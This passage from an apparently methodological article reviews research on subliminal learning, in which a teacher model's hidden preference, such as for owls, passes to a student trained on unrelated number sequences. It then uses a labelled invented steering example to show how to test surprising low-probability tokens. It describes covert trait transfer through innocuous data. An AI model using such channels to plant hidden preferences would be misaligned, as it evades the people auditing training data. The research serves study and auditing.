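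Similar rows explain at most a small part of the link between numbers and animals. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in two Llama 3.1 models. The correlation between row similarity and how strongly a number promoted an animal was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so row similarity accounts for roughly 4% and 1% of the variation. The proposed two-way link was also weak. Numbers that an animal prompt promoted were only slightly more likely than others to promote that animal in return, with correlations of 0.109 and 0.085.

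Two Qwen3 models write numbers digit by digit, so they have no single row for "087". Velmurugan found no positive link for three-digit numbers in these models. Averaging the log-probability per digit over numbers of different lengths seemed to produce a link, but it disappeared after correcting for length.

### Editing the output matrix

The clearest evidence that similar rows can pass on a preference comes from an intervention in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, June 2026). Madl trained a teacher version of Pythia 410M to favour one token, such as "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's next-token distributions on strings of random tokens, but left the favoured token out of the loss. The student's probability for that token on neutral prompts still rose from about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to an average of 0.51 across five teachers, an increase of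 9.6 nats in log-odds.

The tokens that rose most with "seven" were other number words, such as "eight" and "nine", whose rows are similar to its own. Madl therefore removed the part of the favoured token's row that it shares with its neighbours:

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{w}$$

**P** projects onto the space spanned by the neighbours' rows, so the new row is at right angles to all of them. After this edit, the student's probability for the token fell below 0.001. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The edit did not change perplexity on ordinary text, and the token's probability stayed at 0.93 in students that had learned it directly.

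The edit also shortens the row, which could lower the token's logit even if the neighbours had no effect. Madl therefore ran another test that left the row alone and excluded neighbours from the training loss. Excluding the nearest 5, 20 and 100 neighbours lowered the token's probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03, while excluding the same number of equally common random tokens did not change it. The opposite test used no trained teacher. Madl added probability to the neighbours in the student's training targets, which raised the favoured token's probability to between 0.07 and 0.13. Adding probability to random tokens instead had almost no effect.

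This is strong evidence that similar rows caused the leakage, but it doesn't show that the far tail carried it. Students that saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position picked up the preference almost as strongly, at 0.51 compared with 0.55. The neighbours of "seven" are also related to it in meaning, unlike "owl" and "087". In a version closer to the original experiments, the teacher favoured a digit and the student trained on number sequences, but the digit's probability rose only to 0.017. The same edit removed this effect, but Madl does not claim that similar rows are the main cause there.

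The rank limit also does not predict how strong the effect is. If it did, models with a larger hidden size relative to their vocabulary would leak less. In the Pythia family, such models leaked more, and the model with the smallest ratio, Gemma-3-270M, leaked the least.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also published in June, argue that the effect depends on a particular fine-tuning method. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

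$$\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{W}_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

The rank *r* limits how many directions the update can use, and α sets its size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights without a rank limit, the transfer disappeared.

The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with its training system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect.

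Similar rows in the output matrix can't by themselves explain why the preference nearly disappears when the system prompt changes, because the matrix is the same under every prompt. But LoRA can't explain the leakage in Madl's main experiments, which trained all of the student's weights. Madl explains how a preference can pass between tokens with similar rows when a student copies a teacher's predictions. Nief and colleagues explain more about when a student trained on sampled numbers picks up a preference, and where in the prompt it takes effect.

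Later results suggest that "artefact" is too strong. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 training examples, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Penalising large weight changes made high-rank students pick up the preference too, and full fine-tuning transferred it when given far more data. They suggest that anything pushing training towards simple updates strengthens the effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia 160M, so LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary.

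Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from how often each number appears. They replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw from the teacher's number frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. Pythia students kept 40–92% of the transfer, but OLMo students kept only 5–36%. If entanglement causes the transfer, frequencies should matter, but they leave most of the effect in OLMo unexplained. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that entanglement across the whole vocabulary is not needed and that a small set of "divergence tokens" carries the preference. These are the rare points where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens.

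*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to one learned direction in the model's internal states, and removing that direction eliminates nearly all of the effect. Similar rows could still play a role. In Madl's students, a single direction in the hidden state accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. Training seems to shift the hidden state in one direction, and the output matrix turns that shift into changes across the vocabulary. The matrix does not need to change, since the leakage in Madl's experiment was just as strong with the matrix frozen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also found that training only the input embeddings strengthened subliminal learning, while training only the output matrix had no comparable effect.

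None of this requires the very unlikely tokens. When Tang and colleagues trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears transferred best if the loss included only the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens at each position. It transferred more weakly if the loss included all 50,304 tokens.

### A real effect with a misleading label

Subliminal learning shows that a pattern in token probabilities can be causal and reproducible without meaning what the tokens' text suggests. For example, a model's preference for owls can make "087" more likely, even though the number has nothing to do with owls. It is easy to invent a connection, such as the digits looking a little like the letters "OWL", but that explanation wouldn't help anyone predict that "23" promotes "cat".

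The same caution applies to "RandomRedditor". After "My name", it might be more likely than "Petroleum" in every retrained copy of the model, and the difference might change predictably when someone edits the hidden state. This would show that the difference has a stable cause, but the cause could still be that the token's row in the unembedding matrix happens to resemble the row of some plausible continuation, with no link between introductions and usernames. A token's text is sometimes a fair guide to the cause, as with "seven" and "eight", but we can't tell when it is from the size of the effect.

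### People often choose unlikely words

A low probability also doesn't show that a token makes no sense. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how highly five open models ranked each token in human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. The median rank was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155. About 18% of the tokens fell outside the top 10 and 8% outside the top 50. If the mean rank is 100, the 8% outside the top 50 must have an average rank of at least 675.

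The excluded tokens were disproportionately content words. Often many words would fit, and the writer picks one that the model ranks low. The writer may also include information that the model couldn't have learned from its training data. In a news report on the US capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, which none of the models were trained on, 24.6% of the tokens were outside GPT-2 XL's top 10 and 14.8% were outside Qwen2-7B's.

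As a group, the low-ranked tokens occurred about as often as the models predicted. Tokens outside the top 50 held about 8% of the probability and made up 8.1% of human choices. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that this match doesn't establish calibration. Like Full-ECE, the comparison pools many tokens, so opposite errors on sensible and nonsensical tokens can cancel out.

A token's probability is a better guide to whether a person would choose it than its rank or cumulative probability. A cutoff that removed every token with a probability below 0.0003 kept 91 tokens per position on average but still excluded 4.2% of human choices. Top-p sampling at 0.9 kept slightly fewer tokens, 86, and excluded 8.8%.

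Most tokens with a probability below 0.0003 are still wrong for any given position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, people choose each token in that group at fewer than one in a million positions on average. There is also less evidence at the analyst's 10⁻⁷. If the model were calibrated, tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁷ or less could together make up at most 0.5% of what people write.

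## How should an analyst test a surprising unlikely token?

Suppose an analyst takes a base model's average hidden state on texts about ships and subtracts its average on other texts. The analyst adds the difference, the "ship vector", to a middle layer while the model processes "My name". "Petroleum" rises from rank 40,000 to rank 300 in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and the analyst suspects that the model links ships with oil tankers. This example and all figures for the ship vector are invented. The closest published parallel is the research on animals and number tokens described in the previous section. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

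### Probability next to rank

Suppose the probability of "Petroleum" rose from 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 8.5 nats. The 299 tokens ranked above it would still hold 99.5% of the probability, and the model would sample "Petroleum" about once in 200,000 draws. The jump in rank therefore wouldn't visibly change what the model writes.

If the logit of "Petroleum" rose from 17 to 24, that accounts for 7 of the 8.5 nats. The other 1.5 nats come from a smaller softmax denominator, which raises every token's log-probability equally, so it can't change their ranks.

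Measuring a change in probability as a ratio rather than a difference can reverse a conclusion. *The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025) measured how much prompts like "you love 087" multiplied the probability of an animal's name. The factors ranged from 0.1 for dogs to 3,363 for hamsters, and the post attributed 78% of the variation to the tiny starting probabilities of rare names. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) later attributed most of this apparent frequency bias to circular analysis. If the probability goes from *Q* to *P*, the log ratio is ln *P* − ln *Q*. Plotting it against ln *Q* puts the same term on both axes, which produces a negative slope even if *P* is unrelated to *Q*. The starting probability explained 70% of the variation in the log ratio, but only 9% of the variation in the difference *P* − *Q*.

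But differences in probability give almost no weight to names that stay unlikely, so the 9% doesn't show that the logits of rare and common names shift by the same amount. Reporting both probabilities is safest.

### Rounding

The 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, and numbers between 64 and 128 in steps of 0.5. Rounding moves each logit by at most half a step, so the rise from 17 to 24 could be off by at most 0.125, and a rise between 64 and 128 by at most 0.5. Both errors are too small to explain a rise of 7 nats, but rounding could explain a smaller one. If the logits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, an error of 0.125 moves a token about 1,900 places near rank 40,000 and about 40 places near rank 300.

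Earlier layers add further errors. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 with another 16-bit format and found a typical disturbance of about 0.026 per logit. This changed a small model's answers to 59 of 100 maths prompts, even though the model always chose its top token. In 30 of the 59, the top two logits were exactly tied.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that if no logit is off by more than a small ε, the error in a token's log-probability is at most about 2ε(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. This limit is close to zero for a near-certain token and largest for very unlikely tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured absolute changes in probability when they ran the same prompts alongside varying sets of other prompts on one processor. Probabilities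 between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. This is consistent with the limit, because a tiny absolute change can be a large fraction of a tiny probability. A logit error of 0.05 moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.0125 and one of 10⁻⁶ by only 5 × 10⁻⁸, although that is 5% of its value.

The remedy is to repeat both runs in 32-bit arithmetic with the same batch of prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports near-zero variance at that precision. Converting saved bfloat16 logits to 32 bits doesn't restore the lost digits. Using 32-bit arithmetic for only part of the network is also risky. Du and colleagues got their two formats to agree more often by recomputing the output layer in 32 bits, but extending this to earlier layers lowered agreement from 63% to 44%.

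### Is it a normal token?

The row-similarity and prompting tests of Land and Bartolo can show whether a token is under-trained. "Petroleum" should pass them, but "RandomRedditor" would fail in GPT-2 XL. The analyst should also decode the token to text and tokenise that text again. If the result differs from the original token, ordinary text never produces the original. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and the version without a space would continue the prompt as "My namePetroleum".

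A token that passes can still have a misleading logit in this context, because even well-trained rows overlap with unrelated ones.

### A baseline for the token

Adding a particular vector can raise the logits of some tokens in almost any context. To check for this, the analyst adds the ship vector in 1,000 unrelated contexts and finds that the logit of "Petroleum" rises by 5.5 on average. Only the remaining 1.5 of the original 7 nats depends on "My name". The analyst then repeats the test for a few hundred words about as common in the corpus as "Petroleum". Their logits rise by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so "Petroleum" is three standard deviations above their mean.

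A similar subtraction works without any intervention. The analyst takes the token's log-probability in the context and subtracts its average log-probability over many contexts. This is close to pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(i, c) = \ln \frac{p(i \mid c)}{p(i)}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the token's overall probability, which averages its probabilities rather than their logarithms. The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose "Petroleum" has a probability of 10⁻³ in one context out of a thousand, where the text is about oil, and 10⁻⁹ in all others. Its average probability is about 10⁻⁶, so a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gives a PMI of 1.6, while subtracting the average log-probability gives 8.5. PMI compares the context with text at large, and the average log-probability compares it with a typical context. The average log-probability is usually better for finding artefacts, because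 a few texts about oil hardly affect it.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, wanted to use PMI to choose between answers to multiple-choice questions, but found that their estimates of an answer's overall probability "vary wildly". Instead, they used the answer's probability after a short neutral prompt from the same task. To score "it was 3am" after "The bar closed because", they divided its probability there by its probability after "because" alone. With the largest GPT-3 model, this domain-conditional PMI raised accuracy on one science test, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another, ARC-Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Dividing by the neutral-prompt probability can therefore remove useful information too.

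The choice of comparison tokens also matters. An informal post, *Was it owl a dream*, found that numbers' logits mostly moved together in published data for ten animals. When the prompt said the model loved peacocks, all the numbers' logits rose by around 9, so even the top numbers barely stood out. For octopuses, even the number with the best result fell by 0.06. The supposedly entangled numbers were just the upper end of each animal's distribution. The author spent one night on this and calls it inconclusive, but the point about baselines is sound, because if every number's logit rises by 9, the numbers' probabilities relative to each other stay the same.

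Velmurugan used the 17 wrong animals as a baseline. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between row similarity and the numbers' effects was 0.108. Subtracting the average correlation for the wrong animals' rows reduced it to 0.046, so more than half of the original correlation was not specific to the right animal.

Baselines can also hide a real effect. If the ship vector makes the model more likely to mention oil in every context, subtracting the average over contexts removes that increase.

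### Searching 128,000 tokens

The analyst found "Petroleum" by sorting the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens. We would expect about 170 of them to rise by at least three standard deviations by chance, since the probability for each is about 1 in 740 on a bell curve. A rise that large would have been fairly surprising if the analyst had named "Petroleum" before looking. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, we would expect 128 chance hits, and trying ten layers and three vector strengths raises that to 3,840.

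The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 128,000 tokens at or below 5%, each token needs a p-value below 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about 4.9 standard deviations. "Petroleum" falls well short of that threshold. The correction is too strict when tokens' logits move together, because there are fewer independent chances for a false alarm. It can also be too lenient, because real logit changes may have heavier tails than a bell curve.

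The published work has the same problem. Chauhan and Shah report that 52 of 56 animals became more likely after a number prompt, but they used the best number for each animal. If each number were equally likely to raise or lower an animal's probability, the best of ten independent numbers would show a rise for 99.9% of animals. They also report a count of 41 animals, based on differences rather than ratios. A difference is positive exactly when the ratio is above 1, so the two counts presumably come from different choices of number.

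Even a short list of tests needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Velmurugan tested whether three measures predicted which of 16 animal preferences a student model would pick up in training. One measure, row similarity, had a correlation of 0.56 and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02. The corrected p-value was 0.078, and Velmurugan did not count the result as a success.

An analyst can also choose the token using half of the prompts and measure it on the other half. This removes luck that comes from the prompts, but not an accidental overlap between the ship vector and the row for "Petroleum", because both halves use the same vector and the same output matrix.

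### Other prompts, vectors and models

The analyst should therefore vary the vector as well as the wording, for example by recomputing the ship vector from different texts about ships. If "Petroleum" no longer stands out, the effect came from something particular to the first set of texts.

Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer shows how far tokens move when the vector has no particular meaning. If "Petroleum" rises at least as far in *r* of *n* random runs, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so one such run out of 999 gives 0.002. To correct for having searched many tokens, the analyst should instead count the runs in which any token rises that far above similar words. In this case nearly every run would contain such a token, so the rise is not evidence of a link. Random vectors may also be too weak a control, because real hidden states vary much more along some directions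 than others. Vectors for unrelated topics, such as cooking or tax law, are a stronger control.

Controls can catch mistakes in the analysis. Velmurugan copied the hidden state from one number prompt into another and measured which prompt the answer followed. The first measure subtracted the receiving prompt's score in a way that made it part of both quantities being compared. This measure failed a test with shuffled prompts, so Velmurugan replaced it before the main runs with a regression that kept the scores separate. The shuffled prompts then had almost no effect.

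Predicting the result before running the test also helps. Madl kept a student network fixed and replaced the output row of its favoured token. Random rows and the rows of distant tokens produced no leakage. Madl had computed each row's overlap with the rows of related tokens beforehand, and across 27 rows, the logit rose more when this overlap was larger (a rank correlation of 0.73).

If the same token rises in models trained from other random seeds, the rise is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The analyst has to recompute the vector in each model, because their internal directions differ. Checkpoints from a single run are weaker evidence, since they share most of their history, but they can show when an effect appeared. Chauhan and Shah found that number prompts raised the probability of 18 of 20 animals in an instruction-tuned Llama model and only 1 of 20 in its base model.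 The two output matrices were nearly identical, so similar rows alone can't explain the difference. They acknowledge that the base model may not treat "you love" as an instruction.

### From token to word to meaning

If a tokeniser splits "Petroleum" into "Pet" and "roleum", a rise in "Pet" after "My name is" might be about "Peter". *Shorter tokens are more likely* points out that a token which begins many words correctly gets their combined probability. A whole word can also reach the output in several ways, with or without a capital letter and in different splits. For a set *G* of spellings, the total is

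$$P(G \mid c) = \sum_{s \in G}\;\sum_{t \in T(s)}\;\prod_k p(t_k \mid c, t_{<k})$$

where *T*(*s*) contains every way of splitting the spelling *s* into tokens. There are too many splits to list for a long phrase, but a single word is manageable. The sum should count only complete words, so that "Pet" followed by "er" doesn't count towards "Pet".

Different spellings of the same answer also split its probability. Holtzman and colleagues note that GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" if the only correct option is "U.S. of A.". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that unlisted strings cannot change which option wins if their total probability is less than the gap between the top two options. For an answer far down in the tail, the unlisted strings almost always have more than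 enough probability to change the result.

To test the tanker story, the analyst lists 40 other words for oil and related things before looking at their probabilities. Their total probability rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, an increase of 1.6 nats in log probability. The smaller denominator raised every token's log probability by 1.5 nats, so the oil words gained only about 0.1 nats relative to the rest of the vocabulary. This is strong evidence against the idea that the ship vector promotes oil in general. The vector could still have a narrower link, for example to one company name.

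An analyst should not compare words with several tokens by their average log-probability per token. This average produced the false link that Velmurugan found in the Qwen models. In one model, the correlation was +0.23 before adjusting for length and −0.03 after.

### Removing the supposed cause

According to the tanker story, the ship vector activates something about oil inside the model, which then raises the logit of "Petroleum". To test this, the analyst can estimate a direction for oil from texts about it and remove that direction from the later layers while adding the ship vector. If the logit now rises by 2 instead of 7, and removing a random direction makes no difference, the oil direction probably contributes to the effect. If the logit still rises by 6.8, the ship vector mostly raises it in some other way. The test can miss a cause that the estimated direction captures badly, and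 a large edit can create effects that never occur in normal use.

Decoding intermediate states cannot replace such a test. When Velmurugan applied the output matrix to the hidden states at each layer, the results looked similar in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. But when Velmurugan copied a state halfway through the network, the final answer followed it strongly in the larger model (a coefficient of 0.77) and hardly at all in the smaller one (0.04).

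Finally, the analyst samples 10,000 continuations with the ship vector and 10,000 without it. Oil comes up in 42 of the continuations with the vector and 40 of those without. The difference of 0.02 percentage points is well within the standard error of about 0.09. A sample of this size would usually detect an increase of 0.25 points, so a smaller effect remains possible. The vector may also have changed the model internally without visibly changing its output. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that training gave Phi-3-medium a clear internal preference for certain answer letters that did not affect the letters it chose.

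### Where to put a cutoff

An analyst who doesn't want to run all these checks on thousands of tokens can ignore those below some probability. Hewitt and colleagues designed their entropy-dependent cutoff for generating text, but it also works as a filter for analysis:

$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here *h* is the entropy of the distribution, and ε is a fixed cutoff such as 0.0009. Li and colleagues use a much lower cutoff to stabilise reinforcement learning, keeping every token with at least e⁻¹³ (about 1/440,000) times the top token's probability. If "is" still has a probability of 0.9 after the intervention, their cutoff is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which keeps "Petroleum" at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Hewitt and colleagues' cutoff removes it.

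The higher cutoff seems the better default for most work on what a model is likely to write, because it removes most artefacts, though it also removes some genuine signal. Hewitt and colleagues point out that no cutoff is guaranteed to keep every possible token, since true probabilities can be arbitrarily small. In Madl's main experiment, the favoured token's probability rose from about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to above 0.5. A filter applied only to the starting distribution would have removed that token, so a study of changes should keep tokens that pass the cutoff in either the starting or the final distribution.

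A softer method is to add a small constant to both probabilities before taking their ratio. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the rise of "Petroleum" shrinks from 8.5 nats to 1.8, while a rise from 1% to 10% barely changes. The analyst should choose the cutoff or constant before looking at the tokens, then check whether the conclusion changes at a value ten times higher or lower.

### What the analyst can write

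For the ship vector, the evidence supports only the wording in the first two rows of this table.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A jump in rank in one run | "'Petroleum' rose from rank 40,000 to 300, with a final probability of 5 in a million." |
| The same rise in 32-bit arithmetic, for a well-trained token, across new prompts | "In this model, the ship vector raises the logit of 'Petroleum'." |
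| A larger rise than for similar words and under control vectors, after correcting for the search | "The ship vector has an unusually strong effect on 'Petroleum' in this model." |
| The same result in models from other seeds | "The effect is not an accident of one training run." |
| A rise in other words for oil, relative to the vocabulary | "The ship vector promotes words about oil." |
| A much smaller rise after removing the oil direction, but not a random one | "The effect depends partly on the model's internal representation of oil." |
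| More mentions of oil in sampled text | "The ship vector makes the model write about oil more often." |
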